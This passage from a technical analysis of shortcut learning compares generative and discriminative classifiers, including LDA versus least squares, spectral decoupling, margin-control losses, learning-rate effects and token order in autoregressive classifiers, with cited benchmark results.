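A background can occupy tens of thousands of pixels that all carry much the same information. Half of a 224 by 224 image is 25,088 pixels. After the first pixel, a model should count none of the evidence as new. If it instead counted only 0.16% of each pixel's evidence as new, the total would reach the core signal of 88.9.

However, the same model would probably count the bird's pixels more than once too. If it overstated the evidence from the bird and the background in proportion to their areas, the background would need about 40 times the bird's area to outweigh the bird in a typical image where the two conflict at σ = 0.15, but only 2.5 times at σ = 0.6. Whether the model follows the shortcut would then depend on the shortcut's size as well as its reliability.

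Wrongly treating features as independent can even help when the shortcut is small. Suppose the core feature appears in three identical copies, the shortcut appears once, and σ is 0.6. If the model treats all of them as independent, minority accuracy rises from 84.3% to 92.6%, while overall accuracy falls from 97.5% to 96.6%. This robustness comes from the relative size of the two features, and the model would lose it by learning the input more accurately.

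Some measurements do show classifiers favoring large features. For example, in Fathi and colleagues' background tests, Stable Diffusion lost much more accuracy than OpenCLIP. They also used scenes of two to five objects, one noticeably larger than the rest, and had each model choose between a correct caption and one with a single object changed. The diffusion classifier's accuracy depended much more than OpenCLIP's on whether the changed object was the large one. The large object's position in the caption also changed, so this gap mixes the effects of size and word order.

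These results don't prove that the diffusion classifier counts evidence more than once. Summing errors over pixels is legitimate if the model infers each pixel from all the others and gives each noise level the right weight. But as Li and colleagues note, diffusion models usually train on a reweighted version of the likelihood bound, and the wrong weights could make large regions count too much or too little.

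Discriminative networks also favor large features, so the preference isn't specific to likelihood scoring. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each image and let the color of each shape predict the label. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger shape, even when its color was the less reliable predictor. Showing whether discriminative networks or models that score by likelihood have the stronger preference would require comparing the two after training on the same images.

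A correction used to detect inputs unlike the training data wouldn't stop a classifier from using the shortcut. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) finds that the background can dominate an input's likelihood, so it subtracts the log-likelihood that a second model, meant to capture only the background, gives the same input. A shortcut background does harm through the part that differs between labels. In a classifier, the correction would subtract the same amount under every label, leaving that difference and the prediction unchanged.

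### The premise that the argument needs

A generative classifier will favor the core feature over a conflicting shortcut only if the core feature provides stronger evidence about the label in the training data and the model weighs that evidence properly. Li and colleagues treat the first condition as nearly true by definition, but a feature can keep its relation to the label on new data and still be noisy. In the altered digits of Jacobsen and colleagues, the extra pixel identified the correct label in every training image, so the handwritten shape could not be more consistent than the pixel.

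An exact model can classify most of the minority correctly even when the core feature agrees with the label less often than the shortcut does. At σ = 0.6, it does so with a shortcut that is right 99% of the time, because a core value far from zero is much stronger evidence than its sign alone.

Checking whether a model's probabilities are accurate on ordinary test data doesn't establish the second condition. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) reports that raw diffusion scores are too noisy to give well-calibrated probabilities, which match how often the classifier is right. One remedy it uses is a temperature, a single fitted number that rescales all the scores. Rescaling shrinks the contributions of the core feature and the shortcut by the same factor, so a classifier that had counted the shortcut 60 times would become less confident but make the same predictions.

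The exact posterior is perfectly calibrated on the training distribution, and it satisfies both conditions when σ is 0.6 and the shortcut is right 90% of the time. In that case, its predictions usually agree with the core feature when the two features disagree, but its minority accuracy is still 11 points lower than that of a model that ignores the shortcut.

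## Whether the benefit comes from modeling the input or from changing the loss

LDA and logistic regression differ in two ways, and the simulations changed both at once. Unlike logistic regression, LDA models the input and doesn't use a loss that drives the weights toward the max-margin solution. If the difference in loss protects LDA from shortcuts, a discriminative classifier trained with a loss that lacks this effect should be protected too.

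### A discriminative loss that gives LDA's weights

Least-squares regression is one such classifier. It treats the label as a number, +1 or −1, and chooses the weights w and an intercept b to minimize

Σ_i (y_i − w·x_i − b)²

Squared-error loss involves no model of how the inputs are distributed, but with two classes and an invertible covariance matrix, its weights point in the same direction as LDA's. This result is an exercise in *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman), and *Link between LDA and OLS* (Vert, 2011) works through the proof.

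The proof is short if the classes are equally common and have means +μ and −μ, which makes the intercept zero. The average of xxᵀ over the data is then Σ + μμᵀ, the covariance within a class plus a term for the distance between the classes. The average of y·x is μ. Setting the gradient to zero gives

(Σ + μμᵀ)w = μ, or Σw = (1 − μᵀw)μ

The bracket on the right is a single number, so w is a multiple of Σ⁻¹μ, as in LDA. According to *Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces* (2018), neither the class proportions nor the numbers used as labels affect the direction of w, although unequal classes change the intercept.

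If least squares were fitted to unlimited samples of Li and colleagues' Gaussian data with σ at 0.15, the core feature would contribute 0.94 to the score on average and the shortcut would contribute ±0.05. With σ at 0.6, they would contribute 0.5 and ±0.4. These are LDA's contributions divided by a constant, so least squares is as robust as LDA when σ is 0.15 and as weak when σ is 0.6, where both classify only 63% of the minority correctly.

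Squared error penalizes margins above 1 as well as those below it. Relying on the shortcut raises the majority's margins and lowers the minority's, so the two groups' margins can't both equal 1. Cross-entropy can approach zero even when the margins are very unequal, as long as they all keep growing.

With enough data, then, a classifier can weigh features as LDA does without modeling the input. But squared error doesn't always prevent shortcut learning, since the networks that learned a digit's color before its shape were trained with that loss.

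### When there are fewer examples than features

The equivalence needs an invertible covariance matrix, but *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization* (2025) notes that the estimated matrix has no inverse when there are more features than examples. Li and colleagues' phase diagrams use 32 examples and 1,024 features. The examples vary around their class means in at most 30 directions, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 994 others. LDA divides by the variance, so its weights depend on how the software handles the zero-variance directions.

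One method adds a small constant to the variance in every direction, but the zero-variance directions still have the smallest variance and can get very large weights. Using the pseudoinverse instead gives them no weight.

The choice can matter even with plenty of data. In Puli and colleagues' data, the core feature always equals the label, so it doesn't vary within a class. The pseudoinverse would give it no weight, and LDA would rely on the shortcut. Adding a small constant instead would give the core feature nearly all the weight.

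Li and colleagues don't say how they handled the singular matrix. The table compares three possibilities for σ = 0.15, a noise variance of 0.36 and a shortcut of size B = 2. The figures are approximations calculated separately using their data model. In the rows marked "rescaled", each feature is first divided by its standard deviation within a class.

| Classifier | Shortcut's contribution relative to the core feature's | Minority accuracy |
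|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.8 times as large | about 20% |
| LDA, small constant added | 2.8 times as large | about 20% |
| LDA, pseudoinverse | dozens of times as large | about 25% |
| LDA, rescaled, then pseudoinverse | 0.05 times as large | about 80% |
| Logistic regression, rescaled | 0.05 times as large | nearly 100% |

The first two rows are the same because both methods reach the same solution. LDA with a small constant added to its variances is equivalent to least squares with a small penalty on the weights. As the penalty shrinks, the solution approaches the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of exactly 1. With noise this strong, the max-margin solution also gives every example a margin of exactly 1, so it is the same vector. Neither switching from cross-entropy to squared error nor modeling the input with this version of LDA would change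 the result here.

Li and colleagues did find differences between LDA and logistic regression at high noise, so they probably used another method. Rescaling the features and then using a pseudoinverse would fit their phase diagrams. By the same approximation, this method makes LDA more accurate than logistic regression on both kinds of test data when B is 1, but only on data where the shortcut fails when B is 2. However, Li and colleagues chose LDA because it treats rotated data in the same way, and it would lose this property if each feature were rescaled separately, since that depends on the choice of axes.

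The last row suggests that much of the benefit could come from knowing how much each feature varies within a class. This is only a small part of the information in p(x|y), and logistic regression can use it without a full model of the input.

### Spectral decoupling

Other discriminative remedies change the loss of a neural network. Spectral decoupling, the method from *Gradient Starvation* that restored the curved boundary between the two crescents, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared scores. Since the labels are +1 and −1, an example's squared score equals its squared margin, and the loss is

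L = Σ_i [ log(1 + e^(−m_i)) + (λ/2)·m_i² ]

Each example's term falls as the margin m grows until s(−m) = λm, then rises. With λ = 0.01, it starts rising at a margin of about 3.4, where the model gives the correct label a probability of 97%.

In the linearized network, weight decay connects the examples. Each one's fading factor depends on the others, through the strengths of the features they share. Under the new penalty those strengths cancel, and each factor settles at a value that doesn't depend on any other example. If the network can fit all the examples, they end up with the same margin m, and the final response to feature j is

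z_j* = m Σ_i U_ij

This is the margin multiplied by the total amount of feature j in the examples. The feature's strength s_j no longer appears, so making one feature stronger can't lower the response to another.

However, the penalty does not always change the balance between features. This loss also depends only on the margin, so it would keep the 5-to-1 ratio from the earlier example unless something in the data distinguished the features, such as examples where the shortcut fails.

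Pezeshki and colleagues tested spectral decoupling on a version of MNIST where the task is to tell digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so shape can predict the label at most 75% of the time. The digit's color matches the label in 80% or 90% of training images, depending on the subset, but in only 10% of test images. Ordinary cross-entropy training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. Spectral decoupling reached 70.0% and 68.4%. A network trained on grayscale images reached 73.0% on the test set.

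An exact model of the training data would score only 10% on this test, because color is right more often than shape in training and the model would follow color whenever the two conflict. Spectral decoupling did better by giving up some of the accuracy that color provided. Pezeshki and colleagues chose its settings using the test environment, and they warn that this isn't possible in general.

They also tested the trained networks on images that contained the color but no digit. Both networks scored 9.4%, so both had learned the shortcut. But the one with spectral decoupling was much less confident, and when a digit was visible, its shape usually outweighed the color. Under step 5 of the argument, generative classifiers should behave this way, but this network does so without modeling the input.

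On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. This experiment used a variant that penalizes the squared distance between the score and a target value, so the loss mixes cross-entropy and squared error. The target and penalty strength were tuned separately for each class, giving four settings in total.

### Margin control

Puli and colleagues give a different explanation for why spectral decoupling works. The theory of gradient starvation assumes that training examples are nearly perpendicular to one another, which isn't true of their synthetic data. Spectral decoupling still raised test accuracy on that data to 100%. They attribute this to the penalty pushing all examples toward the same margin, which a model can't achieve by relying on a shortcut that sometimes fails.

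A "margin control" loss falls as the margin grows to some value and rises beyond it. Spectral decoupling is one example. Another, σ-stitch, is ordinary cross-entropy up to a margin u, but treats a larger margin m as if it were 2u − m, so overshooting u by 1 gives the same loss as falling short by 1. A third adds a penalty of λ log(1 + f(x)²), where f(x) is the score, and a fourth, σ-damp, scales down large scores before computing the cross-entropy.

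These losses also worked on a two-layer network trained on the synthetic data. It reached 100% test accuracy, while the same network trained with plain cross-entropy stayed below 50%.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on three benchmarks, averaged over two training runs. Puli and colleagues chose the settings for these results using average accuracy across the classes, so they didn't need to know which examples belonged to the minority.

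| Loss | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 69.1% | 57.5% | 60.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 78.7% | 70.3% | 67.8% |
| Log penalty | 77.9% | 74.2% | 66.8% |
| σ-damp | 74.8% | 70.8% | 65.6% |
| σ-stitch | 74.5% | 76.7% | 66.0% |

Every margin-control loss improved on cross-entropy on every dataset. Most did better when the researchers used group labels to choose the settings. The log penalty, for example, reached 82.8% on CelebA.

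The theory doesn't fully explain these gains. The proof that equal margins force a linear classifier to use only the core feature requires more examples than features. With fewer examples, as Puli and colleagues acknowledge, many classifiers give every training example the same margin. One of them, in the second row of the earlier table, relies mostly on the shortcut. The paper's benchmark networks all have enough parameters for the same problem to arise. Puli and colleagues trained these networks with weight decay, and suggest that using such a penalty to choose among equal-margin solutions still works better than choosing the max-margin solution.

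### Large learning rates

Changing the training settings can also help, without a new loss. In Puli and colleagues' CelebA experiments, worst-group accuracy under plain cross-entropy varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay. In the best run, the loss was about 0.4 on both the majority and the minority. The researchers conjectured that large learning rates and strong weight decay imitate margin control by keeping the margins from growing.

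Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, studied the learning rate more widely. Accuracy on test sets where the shortcut was no longer informative generally rose with the learning rate. For a ResNet-18 on colored digits, it ranged from 68.3% to 91.5%. For a ResNet-50 on pairs of digits, where the brighter digit was the shortcut, it ranged from 42.0% to 95.7%. The effect was smaller for a transformer on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%.

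Their results contradict the conjecture about equal margins, because the more robust networks had less equal losses. On both digit datasets, the networks trained at a high learning rate were more robust, and the majority's average loss was a smaller fraction of the minority's. On the paired digits, this fraction was 0.0095 at a low learning rate and 0.0000074 at a high one.

Barsbey and colleagues propose almost the opposite explanation. A large learning rate makes the scores grow quickly while the network still relies on the shortcut. The network then becomes confidently wrong about minority examples, which dominate the gradient. In a batch of nine majority examples with a margin of 3 and one minority example with a margin of −3, the minority example supplies about 69% of the total of the fading factors s(−m). If all the scores double, its share rises to 98%. In the experiments, accuracy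 was strongly correlated with the largest share of the loss that came from minority examples during training, but this doesn't prove that the larger share caused the improvement.

If this explanation is right, fading gradients help make the network robust, as Chou and Hoang also argued. Non-saturation then can't be the only way to achieve robustness. Which way works best may depend on whether the minority examples produce large enough updates before the network memorizes them.

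Other settings had similar effects. On colored digits, Barsbey and colleagues reached a best accuracy of 92.2% by varying the learning rate, 91.8% with focal loss (which gives more weight to examples the network predicts poorly) and 89.7% with a penalty on squared weights. On another dataset, which paired digits with photographs, the corresponding figures were 47.5%, 40.4% and 47.1%. The study didn't test spectral decoupling or the other margin-control losses, so it doesn't show whether those losses give any further benefit once the learning rate is well chosen.

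### Separating the two explanations

Li and colleagues compared their generative classifiers with ordinary cross-entropy training and with three methods that reweight or rebalance the examples. None of these baselines limits the margin or uses squared error. They tried four learning rates and four weight-decay settings for each image network, so poor tuning is a less likely explanation for their results.

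Comparing results across papers does little to fill this gap, because their baselines are too far apart to show which approach is better. On Waterbirds, Li and colleagues' generative classifier scored 79.4% on the worst group, and spectral decoupling scored 78.7% in Puli and colleagues' experiments. But Li and colleagues trained every network from scratch, and ordinary cross-entropy scored 32.2% in their paper, compared with 69.1% in Puli and colleagues'.

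One of their experiments does bear on the question. They trained the same transformer on CivilComments in three ways. The first, generative version started each comment with a symbol for its label. The second put the symbol at the end, so the network learned to model the text without knowing the label and then to predict the label from the text. The third learned only to predict the label. Worst-group accuracy was 61.4% for the generative version, 35.4% for the second and 35.7% for the third.

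Modeling the text therefore didn't help when the label still came from an output trained with cross-entropy. This counts against the idea that modeling the input improves a network's features in general. It leaves open whether the generative version did better because it had to learn how the text depends on the label or because it had no cross-entropy loss on the label. The generative version also had lower average accuracy than the label-only version (79.8% vs. 91.4%), so some of its gain may reflect a trade-off that a discriminative model could make too.

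The same architecture could separate these explanations if researchers trained it in four ways:

- to predict the label from the text, with cross-entropy;
- to predict the label from the text, with squared error or a margin-control loss;
- to predict the text from the label, as a generative classifier;
- in the generative form, but with cross-entropy on the label probabilities that Bayes' rule gives.

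The fourth model would have the same form as the generative classifier but a different objective, just as logistic regression has the same form as LDA. If it did as badly on the minority as the first model, the generative form alone would offer no protection. If the second model matched the third, changing the loss would be enough, and modeling the text would take more compute for the same benefit. If the third still did better than the second, learning how the text depends on the label would provide a benefit that these losses don't.

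All four models would need equally careful tuning, including of the learning rate, without using group labels. Their worst-group accuracies should be compared at the same average accuracy, so that no model looks better just because it was tuned to trade average accuracy for worst-group accuracy when the others could have been too. The test should also be repeated with different amounts of data, because on Gaussian data least squares matches LDA when examples are plentiful but can match logistic regression when they are scarce.

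## How little of the likelihood depends on the label

The generative loss looks like an alternative to cross-entropy, but it contains a cross-entropy loss of its own. By Bayes' rule, p(x|y) equals p(y|x) p(x) / p(y). Taking the negative log of both sides gives

−log p(x|y) = −log p(y|x) − log p(x) + log p(y)

The first term on the right is the cross-entropy loss of the classifier derived from the generative model using Bayes' rule. The second is the model's loss on the input without the label, with p(x) = Σ p(y′) p(x|y′). The third is constant because the label frequencies don't change during training.

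In the earlier example with a shortcut of 5y and a core feature of y, the Gaussian model's cross-entropy term also has almost no gradient left by training time 0.85, because the log-odds for the correct label have reached about 30. By then the core feature's mean has moved only 57% of the way to its target. Nearly all of the gradient that moves it the rest of the way comes from −log p(x).

The term −log p(x) doesn't contain the correct label, but the model can still learn from it how the core feature differs between the classes. The model infers that an input with a shortcut of +5 almost certainly belongs to class +1, so moving that class's core mean toward the observed value makes the input more probable. On a minority example, the model infers the wrong class, and −log p(x) moves the core mean in the wrong direction, but the cross-entropy term is large on those examples and outweighs it.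 Once the shortcut separates the classes, the model learns about the core feature mostly by sorting inputs into clusters, primarily according to the shortcut.

### A few nats among thousands

The label can also account for only a small part of the loss. Knowing the label lowers the best possible loss by an average of I(x; y), the mutual information between the input and the label. This can't exceed the uncertainty about the label, which is at most log C for C classes, or 0.69 nats for two classes, 2.30 for ten and 6.91 for a thousand. The total loss on a small color photograph is thousands of nats.

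*Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (2016) reports that an ImageNet label carries about 0.003 bits of information per pixel for 32 by 32 pixel images. Giving an autoregressive model the label barely changed its likelihood, but made the images it generated look much better.

Fetaya and colleagues raised this as an objection to generative classifiers. A model that gives each of C labels the same probability loses only log C, so likelihood training rewards accurate classification only slightly. They tested this with a flow model, an invertible network that computes exact likelihoods, and gave each class its own Gaussian in the network's output space. The table compares plain likelihood training with two ways of strengthening the label term. The loss is in bits per dimension, where a dimension is one color value of one pixel.

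| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 loss | MNIST accuracy | MNIST loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 56.8% | 3.47 | 96.9% | 0.95 |
| Extra cross-entropy term | 83.2% | 3.54 | 99.0% | 1.10 |
| Separate outputs for the label | 84.0% | 3.53 | 99.3% | 1.00 |

With the extra term, the loss was

−log p(x|y)/D − log p(y|x)

where D is the number of dimensions, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Substituting the decomposition shows that the label term now has 3,073 times the weight of −log p(x). The increase from 3.47 to 3.54 bits per dimension looks small, but it adds up to roughly 150 nats per image. Ignoring the label completely would have cost only 2.3 nats, so plain likelihood training would never have made that trade.

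Strengthening the label term this much also brings the loss closer to ordinary cross-entropy, so it could bring back the reliance on shortcuts. Fetaya and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

The plain method worked much better on MNIST, and Fetaya and colleagues traced the difference between the datasets to how much of an image can be predicted from its label. Most of a digit's pixels are predictable once you know it is a 7, but the label "cat" gives little information about the cat's pose or surroundings in a photograph. To isolate this cause, they replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with grayscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The digits were about as easy to classify as before, but the images were much harder to model, with the loss rising from 1.10 to 4.58 bits per dimension.

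They then blended pairs of images from different classes. A good model should assign the blends low probability. The model trained on plain MNIST rejected at least one blend in 99.5% of pairs, but the CIFAR-10 model accepted every blend. The model trained on digits with photographic backgrounds behaved like the CIFAR-10 model.

This explains why the likelihood failed to detect blends, but it's weaker evidence about accuracy. Fetaya and colleagues trained these models with the extra cross-entropy term, and accuracy stayed at 98% even with the sharpest backgrounds. The backgrounds also weren't shortcuts, because they had no relation to the digits.

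### High accuracy without a stronger label term

Later models were much more accurate. In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) trained a diffusion model to maximize likelihood, with no extra loss term for the label. It classified 95.04% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, with a loss of 3.11 bits per dimension. A comparable discriminative network classified 95.42% correctly.

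The same has happened on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk, 2026) reports 81.3% accuracy for an autoregressive classifier and 77.2% for a diffusion classifier. DINOv2, a strong discriminative method, reached 82.7% with a model of similar size.

So likelihood training doesn't have to produce a poor classifier, but the arithmetic behind the objection still holds, and a good likelihood can't guarantee good accuracy. A model's excess loss over a perfect model of the data is the sum of its excess losses on the input and on the label. Neither can be negative, so a model within 0.1 nats of perfection would have to be a nearly perfect classifier. Real models are much further away. The best likelihood that Zimmermann and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 is 2.49 bits per dimension, so their own model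 was at least 1,300 nats per image short of perfection.

A generative classifier with errors in its likelihoods could still classify well, because errors that are the same under every label cancel in Bayes' rule. Whether they cancel depends on the network and how it learns, and is hard to infer from the size of the loss.

Other results also show that better image modeling does not always bring better classification. When Sudakov and colleagues scored a diffusion model with the weights that give the true likelihood bound, its ImageNet accuracy was 66.3%, compared with 75.1% when all noise levels had equal weight. They also compared two sizes of LlamaGen, an autoregressive image model, and found that the larger one generated better images but classified only 55.9% correctly, against 64.0% for the smaller one. Li and colleagues point out that mixing a classifier's p(x|y) with any distribution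 that ignores the label leaves its predictions unchanged, however bad the generated images become.

High accuracy didn't bring much robustness either. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Zimmermann and colleagues measured an accuracy of 76.2% for their model and 74.4% for the discriminative network. Excluding corruptions that add noise, which a diffusion model learns to remove, the accuracies were 75.7% and 80.2%. These tests didn't involve shortcuts in the training data.

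### What the core feature can still save

The label's small share of the loss matters more when there is a shortcut, because the shortcut uses up part of it. The chain rule of mutual information splits what the two features tell about the label into two parts:

I(shortcut, core; y) = I(shortcut; y) + I(core; y | shortcut)

The last term is a conditional mutual information. It measures how much the core feature adds about the label for someone who already knows the shortcut. Suppose that the two classes are equally common, the core feature determines the label, and the shortcut agrees with the label in a fraction ρ of the examples. Then

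I(core; y | shortcut) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

This is 0.325 nats when ρ is 0.9, 0.199 when it is 0.95 and 0.056 when it is 0.99.

If a discriminative classifier already makes full use of the shortcut, the core feature can reduce its average loss by at most 0.325 nats when ρ is 0.9. Mutual information is symmetric, so if a generative model already predicts the core feature from the shortcut as well as possible, the label can improve that prediction by at most the same amount. Learning how the core feature depends on the label therefore has no larger potential effect on the generative loss than on the discriminative loss.

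A flexible generative model can forgo this reward and still model the entire input. It only has to use

p(x|y) = p(shortcut|y) · p(core|shortcut)

In the balanced version of Waterbirds, such a model would generate the background from the label and the bird from the background. Given "waterbird", it would generate water 95% of the time, and given water, it would generate a waterbird 95% of the time, in as much detail as the data contain. Ignoring the label, its distribution over photographs would be exactly right. But given the background, the bird's probability would be the same under both labels, so it would cancel in Bayes' rule. A classifier built from the model would therefore use only the background and misclassify every minority example. The model's average log-likelihood would be 0.20 nats per photograph lower than a perfect model's.

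This is a counterexample to the claim that a generative classifier can't ignore the core feature. The model has learned what birds look like, as step 4 of the argument requires, but it hasn't learned to connect their appearance to the label.

The simple Gaussian model with a separate gradient for each feature can't fail this way. It treats the features as independent within a class, so it can predict the core feature only from the label. Conditioning on the label therefore raises the core feature's log-likelihood by the full 0.69 nats, however reliable the shortcut is. A more flexible model lacks this protection because it can also learn how the features depend on each other.

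The two losses also distribute the saving across examples in the same way. When ρ is 0.9, using the core feature saves 0.105 nats on each majority example and 2.30 on each minority example, so the minority provides 71% of the total saving despite making up a tenth of the data. A discriminative network could get some of that saving by memorizing the minority examples' labels, and a generative one could do so by memorizing which bird appeared in front of which background. The ceiling limits only the size of the saving, so the two models can still differ in what they learn.

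### Shortcuts between the parts of an input

Autoregressive models show how this could happen in practice, because their loss adds up over the parts of the input:

−log p(x|y) = −Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1), y)

The parts are usually tokens, such as pieces of words or codes for patches of an image. Predicting the next token means choosing one from a fixed vocabulary, so each step is a classification problem with its own cross-entropy loss. If the earlier tokens are enough to predict the next one confidently, the gradient at that step shrinks, and the model learns little more about how that token depends on the label.

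Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) showed in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that next-token training can fail badly on a simple puzzle. Several paths of equal length lead from a central node, and the model must write the path that ends at a given goal. It receives a shuffled list of all the connections, followed by the start and the goal. During training, it predicts each node on the path given the correct earlier nodes, a practice called teacher forcing.

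After the first step, only one connection leads onward from each node, so the model can look up the next node and ignore the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. Only the first step is hard, because the model has to trace the path back from the goal to choose a direction.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, another type of sequence model, on 200,000 graphs until the models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same kind, the models found the right path no more often than guessing would, which is about half the time when there are two paths. When given a random first node, the models followed the path from that node nearly every time on most types of graph, whether or not it led to the goal.

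Their explanation closely resembles gradient starvation. Once the model can look up the later nodes, those nodes no longer help it learn to trace the path backward. It has to learn the whole procedure from the loss on the first node, which falls only if every step is right. Two changes to training support this explanation. Models that wrote the path in reverse, from the goal to the start, learned the task easily. Hiding the earlier nodes during training, which makes the cheat impossible, also worked on some of the easier graphs, but on most graphs the models failed to fit even the training data.

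In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) later disputed how general the problem is. Ordinary training still failed on graphs with only nine nodes, even with a constant supply of new graphs. But small changes made the task learnable, such as masking some of the earlier nodes or allowing any node on the path to be the goal. Varying the goal leaves the cheat available, so the cheat can't be the only cause of the failure. Frydenlund argues that the model needs training examples that break the backward search into smaller problems. None of the fixes kept working as the graphs grew.

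*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reproduced the failure and found the first node particularly hard to learn in isolation, which fits Frydenlund's view that the missing intermediate steps matter. The training data also matter. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used a fixed set of 200,000 graphs and got worse results from two earlier methods than their developers had. It attributes the difference to the developers' use of new graphs in every batch.

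Predicting further ahead can also help. *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) solved several versions of the puzzle by adding extra tokens that predict later parts of the path. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), Huang, Zhou and colleagues trained some models to predict the next token and others to predict the next two. With two paths of five nodes, the next-token models stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they were trained on, while the two-token models reached 100% with 500,000 examples. Both generated one token at a time at test time, so the difference came from training.

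Huang and colleagues then used trees that branch at every step, which rules out the cheat. Next-token training now improved with more data and larger models but still trailed in most settings. In their analysis of a simplified two-layer transformer, the extra prediction gives the first layer a separate gradient for finding the goal, and the second layer can then work backward from the goal.

In a generative classifier, the label corresponds to the goal, and the background can correspond to the earlier nodes. The comparison is inexact because the goal in the puzzle adds nothing after the first step, while a label can still reduce the loss on the core feature by up to 0.325 nats if the shortcut fails 10% of the time. The puzzle also has no shortcut that stops working on new data, since looking up the next node is a correct rule. But it shows that a network can learn to predict almost every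 token and still miss the most important dependence.

### The order of the tokens

When the model predicts a shortcut and a core feature one after the other, their order determines how much knowing the label can reduce the loss on each. The table uses the same data as before, in which the core feature determines the label.

| Order | Agreement of shortcut with label | Saving on shortcut | Saving on core feature |
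|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut first | 90% | 0.368 nats | 0.325 nats |
| Shortcut first | 99% | 0.637 nats | 0.056 nats |
| Core feature first | 90% or 99% | 0 | 0.693 nats |

The total is always 0.693 nats, and a perfect model would give the same classifier whichever feature comes first, but an imperfect model might not. A model that ignores the label after the first feature classifies by that feature alone, which does no harm if the core feature comes first but is a problem if the shortcut does.

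Choosing between these orders isn't simple for photographs, because the object and the background each cover many tokens. Many autoregressive image models use raster order, left to right and top to bottom, like text. Sudakov and colleagues compared a model trained in raster order with one trained on random orders. The random-order model can score the same image in several orders and average the log-likelihoods. They trained both models on ImageNet and also tested them on artistic renditions, sketches and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because standard networks misclassify them.

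| Scoring order | ImageNet | Renditions | Sketches | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raster | 70.1% | 35.1% | 30.1% | 17.4% |
| One random order | 67.0% | 35.1% | 28.9% | 11.0% |
| Average of 20 random orders | 76.9% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 14.6% |

Averaging predictions over 20 random orders improved accuracy on ImageNet and improved it more on renditions and sketches, but it did worse than raster order on ImageNet-A. It also took 20 times as many passes through the network. The gains don't show that random orders made the model rely less on shortcuts, because averaging predictions often improves accuracy even without a shortcut, and a single random order was no better than raster order on any of the four tests.

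Measurements on individual tokens fit the information argument more closely. Sudakov and colleagues measured how often the likelihood of a single token identified the class. This accuracy rose until about 70 of the image's 256 tokens were visible, then fell. They suggest that later tokens are easier to predict from their neighbors, so the label would add less information. In maps of the evidence, a single token order highlighted small parts of the object, while the average over 20 orders showed more of its shape.

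They repeated the comparison on three datasets with realistic shifts, training a separate model for each order. For the larger models, averaging over random orders raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 59.4% to 63.9%, and accuracy on new satellite images from FMoW from 18.9% to 27.3%. Accuracy on data like the training data also rose, by 22 points on FMoW, so these gains may reflect a generally better model. The Camelyon result is clearer because both models detected tumors with 99.6% accuracy on images from the training hospitals. On images from a new hospital, the raster model scored 50.1%, about the same as guessing, and the random-order model scored 76.3%.

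### The position of the label

The label is one more token, and its position can change too, as in Li and colleagues' CivilComments experiment. The label-first and label-last versions of their transformer model the same joint distribution:

p(y) p(x|y) = p(x) p(y|x)

The label-first and label-last versions have the same loss, apart from the constant for the label frequencies, by the decomposition at the start. They also have the same architecture and number of parameters, so perfect training would have produced identical classifiers. Instead, the label-last version scored 91.7% on average and 35.4% on the worst group, while the label-first version scored 79.8% and 61.4%.

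Modeling all of x was therefore not sufficient. The label's small share of the loss wasn't the problem. In the label-last version, the label was one token in a sequence of up to 512, yet average accuracy was as high as when the model was trained to predict only the label.

In the version with the label last, the network predicts the label in a single step from everything it has read, so any feature that predicts the label well enough is enough. The losses on the words don't depend on the label, so they can't correct the network's reliance on such a feature. When the label comes first, it can affect the prediction of every word, and the classifier adds up these effects. A model could still predict later words from earlier ones and ignore the label, but this one apparently didn't do so enough to lose its advantage.

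The size of that advantage is uncertain. The discriminative transformer in Li and colleagues' main comparison scored 53.3% on the worst group, though with a different architecture, so the discriminative versions in this experiment were weak. The generative classifier may also have used a different threshold. Li and colleagues' general algorithm multiplies p(x|y) by p(y), but they describe the text classifier as picking the label with the lowest loss on the comment, which would leave out p(y).

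Leaving out p(y) treats toxic and non-toxic comments as equally common, when most comments in the dataset are not toxic. If one comment in ten were toxic, the omission would add ln 9, or 2.20 nats, to the evidence for "toxic". The classifier would then catch more toxic comments, including those in the minority group that Li and colleagues used to measure gradients, but would also wrongly flag more non-toxic ones. That would produce the same pattern of higher worst-group accuracy and lower average accuracy. To check, researchers could lower the label-last model's threshold for "toxic" until its average accuracy also fell to 79.8%, then see how much of the 26-point gap on the worst group remained.

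## Tests of the argument on trained networks

Li and colleagues compared generative and discriminative classifiers on five benchmarks, of which only CivilComments is a text dataset. They trained all the classifiers from scratch, so differences in earlier training couldn't explain the results. They chose settings and stopping points by class-balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) on held-out data from the training distribution. They did this without group labels, as an engineer who didn't know about the shortcut would have to.

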